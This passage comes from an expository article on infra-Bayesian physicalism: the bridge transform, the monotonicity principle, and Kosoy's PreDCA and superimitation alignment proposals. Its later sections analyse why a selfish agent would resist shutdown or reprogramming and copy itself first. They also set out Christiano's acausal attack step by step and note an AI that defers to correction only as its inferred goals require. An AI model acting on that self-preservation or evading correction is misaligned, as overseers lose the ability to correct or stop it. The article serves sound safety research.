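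The method fails if the environment responds to what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if it expects the agent to take just that box when it is full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the second box empty, and the agent never faces the full box that would expose the mistake. In the worst case, then, the second box is empty whatever the agent's policy.

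The applicant for the security guard job is in the same position. An interviewer who expects theft does not hire the applicant, so nobody finds out whether the applicant would have stolen. In the worst case, the interviewer expects theft whatever the applicant's policy is, so honesty gains the applicant nothing. If the interviewer hired a few people at random, they would sometimes discover that their expectations were wrong, and the infra-Bayesian applicant would have a reason to be honest. Kosoy suggested that designers could get a similar effect by making the agent's own actions slightly random, but she called this "a little hacky". It would also bring back the danger that a robot drops the anvil by chance.

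An infra-Bayesian agent can rely on its guaranteed payoff against opponents that do not predict it, even if it has no model of them and shares no oracle with them. This payoff is as good as the Nash equilibrium payoff in matching pennies, but in the prisoner's dilemma it is only the reward of 1 for defecting. In 2021 Kosoy hoped to prove that such agents settle on rationalizable strategies, which a player could justify by assuming that all players are rational, but she had not yet worked out a proof.

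### Robust reinforcement learning and the fixed channel

Since at least 2005, researchers have studied agents that plan for the worst case in *robust Markov decision processes*. An ordinary Markov decision process has a probability distribution over the next state for each pair of state and action. The robust version replaces each distribution with a set of distributions, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst case. The 2026 paper did not test such an agent, but one that knew the same ranges for the two arms would also have pulled the second. The interval experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer infra-Bayesianism to the older method.

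There is a stronger case that the theoretical work added something. According to Appel and Kosoy, most research on learning in robust processes assumes that each set is a ball of distributions around a central one, and that the agent trains in a simulator that follows the central distributions, which requires the simulator to be accurate. Their agent learns from the real environment, and the sets can have any convex shape. In effect, a robust process is one partial hypothesis, and the agent learns which of many such hypotheses is true.

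For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, they prove a regret bound of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, up to logarithmic factors. They assume that some permitted behaviour of the environment keeps the expected reward from any point to the end of an episode at 1 or less. The best earlier bound, which did not need this assumption, was of order $H^2\sqrt[3]{SAT^2}$. To halve its average regret per episode, an agent needs about four times as many episodes under the new bound and eight times as many under the old one. The proof works with hypotheses that are inequalities, so the difficulty in Kosoy's thesis does not arise in every setting.

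The earlier bound came from research on two-player zero-sum games, and a robust process is equivalent to such a game. This suggests that the theorems do not need a new model of the agent. The boundary between agent and environment is the same in Kosoy's thesis and the 2025 paper as in AIXI.

Planning for the worst case still makes up for some of what the dualistic model leaves out. The regret bounds hold for every way of choosing outcomes from the credal sets. They therefore cover a predictor that has read the agent's code and responds to that particular agent, as long as the outcomes stay within the sets. A hypothesis can also leave open the effects of heat from the agent's processor, and the bounds will hold whatever those effects are.

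The theorems do not allow for changes to the agent, such as a magnet on its chip or a new policy from its engineers, and no credal set over outcomes can fix this. Like AIXI's optimality theorems, they concern only reward. Kosoy told Filan that human values may not be expressible in terms of an agent's inputs and outputs. She planned to apply infra-Bayesianism to agents that are part of the physical world. The theory that followed, infra-Bayesian physicalism, replaces hypotheses about percepts with beliefs about physics and computations, and uses a bridge transform to derive which computations the world runs.

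## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and the question of which computations the world runs

The regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents treat the agent as separate from the world. In late 2021, Kosoy and Appel proposed a theory without this separation in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. In their theory, the agent is a program. It exists if the world runs that program, and its experiences are the inputs on which the world runs it.

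### What percepts make complicated

A hypothesis about percepts needs a bridge rule to locate the agent's camera and motors in the physical world. No law of physics singles out one camera, so the bridge makes the hypothesis longer. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge probably takes more bits to describe than the laws themselves. They also point out that a bridge to a random clump of dust in space is about as hard to specify as a bridge to a robot. An agent with a simplicity prior therefore starts out finding it about as plausible that it is the dust as that it is the robot.

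A long bridge does little harm to a predictor, because the predictor's total error grows only in proportion to the length of the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel argue that a long hypothesis can do much more harm in other kinds of learning. Suppose an agent has to enter a password of $n$ binary digits and gets no reward until it enters the right one. The password adds only $n$ bits to the hypothesis, but the number of attempts grows as $2^n$, which is about a million when $n$ is 20.

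Hypotheses about percepts also give the agent's sensors an importance that they do not have in physics. If someone throws a towel over the camera, every pixel turns black. This event is very simple to describe in terms of pixels, so a hypothesis needs few extra bits to include an exception for it, such as the strength of electromagnetism doubling once every pixel is black. An agent whose camera has never been covered has no evidence against the exception and has to take it seriously. In terms of particles, a camera is complicated, so a law of nature that mentioned one would be very long. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later post that credits Kosoy with all of its mathematics, calls this the problem of privilege and describes it as the main motivation for the theory.

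The last complaint that matters here is about origins. People who learn that evolution explains their existence can count this in the theory's favour, and then use the theory to predict that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. A dualistic agent takes its existence for granted, so a theory that makes its existence likely gains nothing over one that makes it a fluke. (Kosoy and Appel also argue that bridge rules leave dualistic agents especially open to acausal attacks.)

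### Beliefs about mathematics and beliefs about physics

The formalism starts with a finite set $R$ of programs and a finite set $\Sigma$ of possible outputs. A computational universe $y$ assigns an output to every program, and $\Gamma = \Sigma^R$ is the set of all computational universes. For example, the program that multiplies 7 by 9 outputs 63 in some computational universes and 42 in others. Only one computational universe can assign the correct output to every program, but an agent with limited computing power does not know which.

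The agent's own source code, $G$, is among the programs. For each history $h$, the computation $G(h)$ outputs the agent's next action. The agent's uncertainty about what it will do is therefore uncertainty about mathematics, like its uncertainty about whether 13,872,901,381 is prime.

Each hypothesis also has its own set $\Phi$ of physical states, so one hypothesis might describe the world as atoms and another as quantum fields. The hypothesis itself, written $\Theta$, is a joint belief over $\Gamma \times \Phi$. For example, if somebody has typed 7×9 into a pocket calculator, $\Theta$ pairs physical states in which the display shows 63 with computational universes in which the program outputs 63. The hypothesis does not refer to percepts, so it needs no bridge rule.

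As in the rest of infra-Bayesianism, $\Theta$ is a set of distributions and the agent plans for the worst case. Kosoy and Appel work with losses instead of rewards, so the worst case is the highest expected loss. They also allow the probabilities in a distribution to add up to less than one, and call the result a contribution. If a contribution is in $\Theta$, so is every smaller one.

### A test for whether the world runs a program

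Soares had complained that nobody had a satisfactory definition of what it means for a machine to contain an algorithm. The bridge transform attempts to provide one: the world runs a program if the physical state would have to be different for the program's output to be different. Suppose nobody has ever worked out 7×9, on a calculator or in their head, and 63 objects have never stood in a 7 by 9 grid. Then everything physical is consistent with 7×9 being 42, so the world has not computed 7×9.

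To express this, the transform adds the set $\alpha$ of computational universes consistent with the physical state. Suppose two programs each output one bit, and the true outputs are 0 and 1.

| Computational universes in $\alpha$ | What the world runs |
|---|---|
| 00, 01, 10, 11 | neither program |
| 00, 01 | the first program only |
| 01 | both programs |
| 01, 10 | something that reveals only that the outputs differ |

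A smaller $\alpha$ means the world runs more programs. The last row shows why the theory uses sets of universes rather than just a list of running programs.

The bridge transform takes $\Theta$ and returns a belief about triples $(y, \alpha, x)$, where $y$ is a computational universe, $\alpha$ is a set of computational universes and $x$ is a physical state. A proposed belief about triples is valid only if replacing the true computational universe $y$ with any other member of $\alpha$, while keeping $x$ fixed, gives a result that $\Theta$ already allowed. If $\Theta$ did not allow the result, the physical state depends on the facts that were changed, and $\alpha$ was too large.

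Formally, a contribution $\theta$ belongs to $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ if it gives weight only to triples with $y \in \alpha$ and if, for every function $s$ from $\Gamma$ to $\Gamma$,

$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi_{\,y\in\alpha}\;(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\theta\;\in\;\Theta.$$

The operations apply from right to left. The first replaces each $y$ with $s(y)$ and leaves $\alpha$ and $x$ unchanged. Then $\chi$ deletes the weight on any triple whose new computational universe lies outside $\alpha$, and $\mathrm{pr}$ discards $\alpha$, leaving a belief about computations and physics that can be compared with $\Theta$.

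### One program and a lamp

Suppose there is only one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output. A lamp is on with probability 0.8 if the output is 0 and 0.3 if it is 1.

| Lamp | Probability if the output is 0 | Probability if the output is 1 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Off | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The last column gives the part of the lamp's behaviour that could arise without the program, and it adds up to 0.5. For example, a device could produce this behaviour by tossing a fair coin. On heads, it ignores the program and turns the lamp on with probability 0.6. On tails, it runs the program and turns the lamp on exactly when the output is 0. The lamp is then on with probability $0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8$ for output 0 and $0.3$ for output 1, as required.

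The test gives the same number. Suppose the true output is 0. Triples in which the world does not run the program, so that $\alpha = \{0,1\}$, get weights of 0.3 (lamp on) and 0.2 (lamp off). The triple in which the lamp is on and $\alpha = \{0\}$ gets the other 0.5. Changing the output to 1 deletes the 0.5 and leaves 0.3 and 0.2, which do not exceed their respective probabilities under output 1, 0.3 (lamp on) and 0.7 (lamp off). The weight of 0.3 could not be any higher, because it already equals the probability that the lamp is on under output 1.

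Kosoy and Appel prove the general rule. The upper probability that the world does not run the program is

$$1 - d_{TV} = 1 - \tfrac12\left(|0.8-0.3| + |0.2-0.7|\right) = 0.5,$$

where $d_{TV}$, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions are. If the lamp behaved identically for both outputs, the upper probability would be 1, and if it were on for 0 and off for 1 without fail, it would be 0.

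The 0.5 is only an upper limit on the probability that the world does not run the program. The lower limit is zero, because a different device could run the program every time and add noise to the result, and the lamp would behave exactly the same.

### Why one probability distribution is not enough

The test fails with ordinary probabilities. An agent certain that 2 + 2 is 4 gives every other answer zero probability. Changing the answer to 5 therefore always produces something the agent has ruled out, so the transform treats the world as computing 2 + 2 everywhere and always.

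Making the agent less confident does not help. Suppose it gives each output of the program a probability of 1/2 and thinks the lamp has nothing to do with the output. If the world did not run the program, the test would allow the output to change from 0 to 1 in every case, which would give output 1 a probability of 1. The agent's single distribution gives it only 1/2, so the test fails. Every belief that passes and whose probabilities add up to one has the world running the program. Knightian uncertainty avoids this because the set $\Theta$ then includes both the distribution in which the output is certainly 0 and the one in which it is certainly 1.

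The agent needs the same kind of uncertainty about its own future actions. If a Bayesian agent were certain what its program would output, it could not consider the consequences of a different output, for the same reason that the evidential rule cannot evaluate an action of probability zero.

### Properties of the transform

Kosoy and Appel admit that the intuition about changing facts did not lead them to the definition, and that most of its justification comes from its mathematical properties. For example, discarding $\alpha$ from the transform's result gives back the agent's original belief, so the transform adds information about which programs run without altering that belief. Applying the transform again, with the sets $\alpha$ themselves treated as the physical states, changes nothing. If some programs' outputs follow from those of other programs, the agent can leave the dependent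 outputs out of the calculation and work them out afterwards.

When the agent learns more, the transform never adds possibilities to its result. This holds both when $\Theta$ narrows and when the agent moves from a coarse description of the world to a finer one, for example from furniture to atoms. The finer description may, however, reveal that the world runs programs that the coarse one had left in doubt.

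Averaging hypotheses before applying the transform can erase the evidence that the world runs a program. Suppose that under one hypothesis a physical bit always equals the program's output, and under another it is always the opposite. Both imply that the world runs the program. But if the agent averages them with equal weight, the bit is as likely to be 0 as 1 whatever the output is. The agent therefore applies the transform to each hypothesis separately, then averages the results using its prior weights. Kosoy and Appel show that this amounts to letting the physical state record which hypothesis it belongs to.

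It remains unsettled whether there is an objective fact about which computations the world runs. If $\Theta$ includes a mathematical fact as certain, that fact always counts as physically present under the transform, so whether it is present looks like a matter of the agent's opinion. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent that has learned the fact is part of the physical world, so the fact is physically present in the agent's memory. They would like a theorem that physicalist agents must agree about which computations are real, because a person and an AI that disagreed about this could not be minimizing the same loss.

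### Goals that survive a change of physics

An agent that wants paperclips may find that the best theory of the world describes quantum fields and has no concept of paperclips. Kosoy and Appel call this an ontological crisis. Soares had raised the same problem for an agent that has to identify carbon atoms in whatever model of physics it adopts.

Giving every hypothesis a translation from its own physical states into a fixed vocabulary of paperclips would not solve the problem, because the translation is another bridge rule with the same faults. It would take few extra bits to add that the strength of electromagnetism doubles if every paperclip is red.

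Kosoy and Appel instead define losses on computations. A loss function $L(y,\alpha)$ depends on what programs output and on which of these facts are physically present, but not on $\Phi$. An agent can therefore replace its theory of physics entirely and keep its goals. Two agents with different cameras and motors can have the same loss function, which Kosoy and Appel consider an advantage for transferring goals from a person to a machine.

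Kosoy and Appel's worked example is an agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. A patch of the grid's history counts as real if it includes everything in the past that determined it and if the world runs the computations that produce each cell from earlier ones. The agent calculates its loss using the real patch that gives it the best result, assuming the worst about the rest of the grid. Gliders count even if the agent does not see them. For an agent that wants diamond, designers would replace the rules of the grid with a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition. Kosoy and Appel do not know what to do if that theory involves chance.

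A glider maximizer has no reward channel to seize, so, like Dewey's agent, it has no motive to fake its percepts. But under the definition, a piece of diamond is real if the world runs the computation that simulates it, and a data centre can run that computation without any carbon. Unless the designers rule this out in the loss function, the agent has as much reason to simulate diamonds as to make them.

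### Responsibility for real memories

To choose a policy, the agent has to ask what would follow if its program $G$ behaved as the policy $\pi$ prescribes. The simplest method, which Kosoy and Appel reject as unfair, is to consider only computational universes in which $G(h) = \pi(h)$ for every history $h$. Suppose someone built a copy of a robot and gave it false memories. Under this rule, the robot would have to choose its policy partly for the sake of what the copy does. It could also never trust its own memory, so it could not learn.

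In their rule the agent is responsible only for real memories. A history $h$ counts as real if the world ran $G$ at every earlier step of $h$ and $G$ chose the actions that $h$ records. The reports in $h$ from the agent's computer must also be correct. Let $C_\pi$ be the set of pairs $(y,\alpha)$ in which $G$ follows $\pi$ on every real history, and let $B$ be the agent's belief about such pairs after the bridge transform. The loss of the policy is then

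$$L(\pi) \;=\; \max_{\theta\in B,\;\mathrm{supp}\,\theta\,\subseteq\, C_\pi}\;\sum_{(y,\alpha)}\theta(y,\alpha)\,L(y,\alpha),$$

where the condition on $\theta$ means that it gives weight only to pairs in $C_\pi$.

The agent's policy fixes what its program outputs wherever the world runs it, so in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, changing the policy changes both twins' moves. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes the result as functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting its program's output everywhere the program runs.

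As a check, Kosoy and Appel translate ordinary hypotheses about percepts into their formalism. They prove that, under this translation, a physicalist agent that cares only about its own experiences assigns every policy the same loss as a dualistic agent would. The proof assumes that nobody simulates the agent on histories that do not happen and, if the agent has a computer, that the other programs on it are independent of what the agent does.

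The condition fails for the security guard applicant. The interviewer's prediction makes the world run the applicant's program on a history in which it is alone with the goods, even if nobody hires the applicant. A physicalist applicant can take this into account, which the infra-Bayesian applicant could not. But a selfish applicant counts every history on which the world runs its program as an experience. Under the definition of selfish loss that Kosoy and Appel adopt, it would get the full benefit of a theft that happened only in the interviewer's prediction. They mention that simulated histories can affect a selfish agent's loss in this way and expect that other loss functions can avoid it, but they leave this for later work.

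### The monotonicity principle

In the lamp example, the transform can limit the probability that the world does not run a program, but not the probability that it does. Kosoy and Appel prove this in general. Whenever the transform allows a triple with a set $\alpha$, it also allows the same triple with any smaller set that still contains $y$. This is because a closer look at the world might always reveal a tiny feature that depends on another program. If the transform could exclude this, a finer description of the world could contradict a coarser one.

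Suppose designers want an agent to prevent a certain program from running, because the program simulates somebody in pain. They set the loss at 10 if the world runs it and 0 if it doesn't. The agent plans for the worst case, which always includes the world running the program somewhere. The agent's worst-case loss is 10 whatever it does, so it has no reason to act.

In general, an agent with loss function $L$ behaves as if its loss were

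$$L_{\max}(y,\alpha) = \max_{\alpha'\subseteq\alpha,\; y\in\alpha'} L(y,\alpha').$$

This function never increases when the world runs more computations. Kosoy and Appel therefore require this property of every loss function from the start, and call it the monotonicity principle.

In reply to a reader, Kosoy gave the example of an agent without memory that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The principle requires the agent to value having both experiences at least as much as having either one alone, and having either one alone at least as much as having neither. The agent may still prefer red to green or green to red.

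Suppose the green room is so unpleasant that the designers consider it worse than no experience at all. With illustrative numbers, the formula changes their losses as follows:

| Rooms the agent experiences | Loss the designers intend | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 10 |
| Green only | 10 | 10 |
| Red only | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

The agent still prefers red to green. But it no longer prefers not existing to being in the green room, and if it is already in the red room, it doesn't object to being in the green room as well.

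### Death as the worst outcome

For a selfish agent, Kosoy and Appel start from an ordinary loss function $L(d)$ over complete lives $d$. They then define

$$L_{\text{phys}}(y,\alpha) = \min_{h\,\text{experienced}}\;\max_{d\,\text{continuing}\,h} L(d).$$

If the agent's experience ends early, taking the maximum gives the loss of the worst life that could have followed. If there are several copies with different histories, taking the minimum means only the copy that does best counts.

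Suppose a robot's full life is ten steps, with a loss between 0 and 1 at each. If it expects a loss of 0.5 at every step, its expected loss for a full life is 5. If it drops an anvil on its chip after four steps, the world stops running its program. The losses from those four steps add up to 2, and the missing six steps count as 1 each, so the total is 8. A selfish physicalist robot that knows what the anvil will do therefore has a clear reason not to drop it, a reason AIXI may lack.

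A physicalist agent should also learn more easily what the anvil will do. Unlike AIXI, it can treat its own chip and an identical robot's as physical objects that obey the same laws and run the same program. If a hypothesis said the world kept running the program after one of the chips was crushed, it would need some other part of the world to depend on the program's output, which should make the hypothesis less simple. This argument doesn't prove what the agent will learn.

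The same calculation applies when a person switches the robot off. Kosoy and Appel write that death must be the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and that this "weighs against getting the agent to shut down". Martin and colleagues suggested using negative rewards as a tripwire for AIXI. That would not work here, because adding a constant to every loss also adds it to the loss of dying.

Replacing the robot's policy is no better from its point of view. If engineers install a different program after step 4, the world no longer runs $G$ on the robot's later histories, and the loss is again 8. The physicalist theory can represent this kind of change, which the dualistic model cannot, but it gives the robot a motive to resist the change.

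The calculation changes if a second robot with the same program is running elsewhere. If that robot will have a full life at a loss of 5, the loss is 5 whether or not somebody destroys the first one. The first robot then has no selfish objection to being shut down. This may not reassure an overseer, because the robot also has a reason to make copies of itself before anyone tries to shut it down, and under the monotonicity principle extra copies can never increase the loss.

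An unselfish agent does not necessarily object to being shut down. A glider maximizer, for example, could accept shutdown if the gliders were safe. It would still resist a shutdown that put them at risk, because the worst outcome for it is the destruction of everything it values. The monotonicity principle therefore does not make every agent fight for its survival, but it does rule out building an agent that would prefer to be off.

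### Four responses and a repair

Kosoy and Appel find all this odd, because people can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. They list four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility:

1. Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but people are not perfect physicalists. Evolution had no need to make them so. The theory may then need an account of dualistic agents in a physical world, including a way to predict which of several copies "I" will turn out to be.
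2. The formalism is wrong. A cheap repair would keep only the cases in which the world runs as little as possible, but this would spoil the transform's behaviour under new information, and Kosoy and Appel expect it to interfere with learning.
3. No agent can be certain that death is the end, because every death is its first. An agent with an open-minded prior gives some probability to an afterlife, so it ranks death above the worst possible outcome. A wish to die can then be reinterpreted as a prior that leans towards disbelief in death.
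4. The principle is correct, and people should accept its consequences.

The third response saves the formalism by making the agent's attitude to shutdown depend on its prior over afterlives. That prior is an awkward basis for a safety argument, since no experience during the agent's life could test it.

They also ask how much harm the principle would do if an AI had learned a person's loss function correctly but had to obey the principle itself. They argue that in all probable scenarios the result would be close to the best for that person. The AI would choose wrongly between the end of everything and something even worse, but they say something must already have gone badly wrong for it to face that choice. It might also create several separate worlds of which only one was good. They see little incentive for this, except perhaps for an AI that serves people with conflicting wishes. Such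 an AI might give Alice and Bob a world each and overlook terrible things happening to a simulated Bob in Alice's world. They add that there could easily be failures they have not thought of.

About a year later, in a comment on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy still called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution she knew of required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". She had found no new problems, and the theory remained her best guess about naturalized induction, but she had made little progress on its open questions.

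*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023) argues that infra-Bayesianism leads to the principle even without physicalism, under some extra assumptions that the post considers reasonable. The post regards this as a significant flaw in the theory's applicability. The example of the program in pain makes the argument plausible. The agent there does nothing because it plans for the worst case and cannot rule out that the bad thing is happening anyway. An agent with a fixed boundary between itself and the world can be in the same position.

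*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops a repair that Kosoy and Appel had considered. Its conservative bridge transform starts from the cases in the original transform where the world runs as little as possible, then adds what consistency requires. The world then runs a program only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. The agent can have any loss function over $(y,\alpha)$, including one under which death is better than a bad life, and a selfish agent no longer has to judge everything by its best-off copy.

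The post gives an example of the drawback. Suppose there are two computational universes and only one physical state, and the agent knows nothing about which universe is correct. Under the conservative transform, the agent concludes with confidence that the world does not run the program that distinguishes the two universes. If the agent then becomes certain of the correct universe, it concludes that the world does run the program. New information has introduced a possibility that the agent had already excluded, which never happens with the original transform. Kosoy thinks that part of the monotonicity principle will still hold after the repair, in that an agent can learn that the world runs a program but can't learn with confidence that it doesn't.

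The repair removes an obstacle to shutdown by letting designers write a loss function under which switching the agent off is acceptable. Neither post proves that an agent with such a loss function would let people switch it off.

### What the theory does not prove

The 2021 theorems concern the bridge transform and the translation of dualistic hypotheses, and none of them shows that a physicalist agent learns anything. Kosoy and Appel say that the absence of bridge rules should let such an agent learn faster, but they acknowledge that they have not yet proved better regret bounds. They also suggest, without proof, that low regret should be achievable if an experiment that causes little loss would reveal the true hypothesis. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still names the missing connection with learning theory as the biggest gap, and calls regret bounds a critical ingredient in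 any proof that an agent is safe.

Kosoy and Appel argue that AIXI's defenders need a new theory even if AIXI's prior is broad enough to include physicalist reasoning. They say a dualistic description of the physicalist prior would have to contain the agent's source code. A highly intelligent agent has long source code by their measure, so a dualistic one would give physicalism a tiny prior weight and need a great deal of data to adopt it. They concede that a physicalist agent likewise gives little weight to dualism.

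The rule about real memories is also provisional. The only result supporting it is that a policy's loss does not depend on what the policy prescribes for histories it could never produce. The theorems cover finite sets of programs and states and a finite lifetime. For infinite sets, the transform is not continuous, so small changes in belief are not guaranteed to have small effects.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism has no counterpart to AIXI either. Kosoy and Appel define an agent's intelligence by how rarely a policy drawn at random would do as well. If one in 1,024 would, the agent scores 10 bits. They expect that programs with arbitrarily high scores exist, but leave the proof and the choice of a natural simplicity prior to future work.

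Kosoy has since sketched what learning could mean for such an agent. In the sketch, the agent learns about mathematics by running computations on a simulator before it acts. Kosoy no longer asks it to learn which physical hypothesis is true, because some experiments on the physical world cannot be undone. The sketch ignores the side effects of running the computations and assumes that the agent can trust the simulator.

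That assumption brings back part of what physicalism was meant to remove. A physicalist agent can represent a magnet on its chip or a false memory, which is an improvement on every dualistic agent. But its rule for choosing policies leaves out histories with false memories or a faulty computer, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* states in a note that formal guarantees require assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory. The missing regret bounds, if someone proves them, will therefore apply only to an agent whose hardware works, and people will have to keep it working.

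## Safety proposals that rest on infra-Bayesian physicalism

Although the regret bounds are missing, Kosoy has argued that a physicalist agent could be safer than a dualistic one. The physicalist agent should be harder to mislead with hypotheses in which somebody is simulating it. It could also use the bridge transform to identify the person it should serve and infer what that person wants.

### The acausal attack

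In an acausal attack, beings who have no causal contact with an agent steer it by making themselves part of a hypothesis that it takes seriously. Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Reflective Oracles*, described the attack for agents with a simplicity prior:

1. The agent's hypotheses include simple universes in which intelligent life evolves.
2. Some of the inhabitants work out that agents elsewhere base important decisions on a simplicity prior.
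3. They pick a place in their own universe that is easy to describe, and write there the percepts that one such agent receives.
4. A program that simulates their universe and reads from that place has then predicted all of the agent's percepts correctly.
5. When the agent faces a decision that matters to the attackers, they write high rewards after the action they want and low rewards after the others.

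The attack relies on a short bridge rule. Suppose the laws of our universe take 400 bits to describe, and the rule that locates the agent's camera takes another 300. The laws of the attackers' universe also take 400 bits. Because the attackers chose an easily described place, locating it takes only 50 bits, and picking out the messages for this agent takes another 100. Their hypothesis is 150 bits shorter than the true one, so it starts with $2^{150}$ times the weight. Until the attackers strike, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no observation reduces this advantage.

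A physicalist hypothesis has no bridge rule, so both hypotheses in the example shrink to 400 bits and the attackers lose their advantage. Kosoy writes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme, that thinking about Christiano's attack led her to formulate the problem that physicalism addresses.

But equal weight still gives the attackers a lot of influence. If their laws took ten fewer bits to describe than ours, their hypothesis would start with about a thousand times the weight of the true one, even for a physicalist. Dropping bridge rules removes one reason to expect the attack to succeed, but does not show that it would fail.

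The whole argument is informal. None of Kosoy and Appel's theorems is about attackers, and the argument compares weights under a simplicity prior that they have not yet chosen.

It is just as uncertain whether the attack would work against a dualistic agent. The attackers would have to guess which agents exist, what priors they use and what they see, which probably means simulating our universe in detail. An agent with limited computing power could not run a hypothesis that contains a civilization doing this. It could not run an exact model of our own physics either, so it would have to compare rough approximations of the two, and the bit counts above are little help in predicting which it would favor. If the attack is impossible, physicalism's answer to it adds nothing to safety.

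### Detecting precursors

In 2022 Kosoy proposed a protocol called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). Under each hypothesis in its prior, the AI looks for the agents that preceded it, decides which of them are human, and acts on their values.

Let $G$ be the AI's program and $H$ another agent's program. $H$ is a precursor of $G$ if $H$ could have followed some policy under which $G$ would never have run. An engineer who could have left the AI switched off is a precursor, and so is a predator that could have eaten one of her ancestors. An agent whose existence depends on what $G$ does is not a precursor, so the AI cannot create a precursor with convenient values.

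The definition gives no answer when a hypothesis makes it certain that the engineer switches the AI on, because it asks what would have happened otherwise, which the hypothesis rules out. Kosoy suggested asking the question of a vaguer version of the hypothesis that leaves the engineer's decision open.

Next, the AI classifies the precursors as benign, malign or irrelevant. Humans should be classified as benign and the predator as irrelevant. If a hypothesis contains a malign precursor, such as a civilization simulating the AI, the AI discards it. Kosoy thought the classifier could use estimates of each agent's intelligence and computing power, and perhaps a rough model of the human brain. She had no concrete plan for building it and listed this among the protocol's main weaknesses. Including this step in PreDCA suggests that she did not expect the physicalist prior alone to stop the attack.

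### Inferring values from a program

The AI then infers what each human precursor wants. A candidate utility function $U$ scores well if the person's program is unusually good at achieving it and if it is short to describe:

$$\text{score}(U) = \log_2 \frac{1}{P_\pi\left[\,U(\pi) \ge U(H)\,\right]} - K(U).$$

The first term is Kosoy and Appel's measure of intelligence, which is based on how rarely a random policy $\pi$ does as well as the person. $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $U$.

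A reader of one summary pointed out that the result depends on how the random policies are drawn. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 yes-or-no choices using a program of 1,000 bits, and random policies are drawn by tossing a coin for each choice. If the agent's real goal takes 100 bits to describe, and one random policy in $2^{5000}$ achieves it as well as the agent does, that goal scores 5,000 − 100 = 4,900. The contrived goal of doing exactly what the program does takes about 1,000 bits to describe, and only one policy in $2^{10000}$ achieves it, so it scores about 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000. Because the contrived goal scores higher, the AI would conclude that the agent wants to behave exactly as it already does.

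Drawing policies from a simplicity prior removes the problem. The agent's own program is then drawn with probability about $2^{-1000}$, so the contrived goal scores roughly zero. The real goal scores 500 if a random policy does as well as the agent with probability $2^{-600}$. Kosoy's later measure of how agent-like a policy is excludes contrived goals for a similar reason.

Finally, the AI combines the utility functions of the people it has found, across all remaining hypotheses, and chooses the policy that best serves the combination.

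All of these steps depend on knowing which programs the world runs. In the detection step, the AI checks whether the world would still run $G$ if somebody had acted differently. It infers the person's values from her whole program, which, unlike a record of her behaviour, also determines what she would do in situations that never arise. Because the AI looks for programs that were running before it was switched on, it gains nothing by later altering people to make them easier to please.

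A dualistic agent would have to identify the person from its percepts. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of an AI connected to sensors on somebody's muscles, which might learn to serve whoever moves the muscles or whatever produces the sensor signals. BoMAI's design penalizes memory use to address a similar ambiguity about its reward. Kosoy hopes to avoid the problem by defining the person as a program, which doesn't depend on where the sensors are.

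### From precursors to a single user

Kosoy soon narrowed the protocol from all human precursors to one user, the agent in the closest causal contact with the AI. The user reads what the AI displays and the AI observes her reply, so each affects the other within seconds. By late 2022 Kosoy also thought that a new argument about agreement made the classifier and the model of the human brain unnecessary.

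Suppose Alice is very influential and Bob, who works beside her, is not. Simulators have more to gain from deceiving Alice. If both are dualistic agents, Alice therefore gives much more weight than Bob to the hypothesis that somebody is simulating her experiences. If both are physicalists, they don't disagree about this. Alice sees Bob every day, so a convincing simulation of her experiences has to run Bob's program too. Bob counts that as a world in which he exists, and gives it about as much weight as Alice does.

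Kosoy generalizes this into the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, under which two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly shared evidence, will arrive at similar beliefs. If an AI and its user are two such agents, the AI would believe in simulators only if the user would too on the same evidence. Since any such simulation must contain the user, the AI would still act for the right person.

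The conjecture is still informal, and its wording needs work. Kosoy notes that infra-Bayesian physicalism has no real rule for updating, so an agent's beliefs after seeing evidence are not well defined. She suggests inferring them from the agent's behaviour.

### Physicalist superimitation

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* presents the revised protocol as *physicalist superimitation*. Superimitation means pursuing another agent's goals significantly better than that agent does. For each hypothesis in its prior, the AI identifies all the agents and then the user among them. If it finds no user or more than one, it discards the hypothesis. Otherwise it infers the user's utility function from her program as it was before the AI began to influence her. It then picks the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses. In a more elaborate version, the possible users bargain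 with one another, and this policy is the outcome if they fail to agree.

The AI's advantage over the user could come from better sensors and more ways to act, but Kosoy finds this disappointing because such a system might be unable to compete with other AI. She prefers to give the AI a faster computer, or one that can run computations the user cannot.

The overview also specifies that a proof should establish alignment, meaning that the AI approximately maximizes the expected value of the user's utility function according to the user's own beliefs. The AI would start from those beliefs, including any mistaken ones, but would then gather far more evidence.

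The criterion does not require corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, which Kosoy considers an unnatural concept that is hard to formalize. She acknowledged in 2022 that once the AI is confident it has identified its precursors, it will defer to them only as far as the inferred utility function requires. If it has identified the wrong person, or misjudged what the right person wants, it therefore has no separate reason to let anyone correct the mistake.

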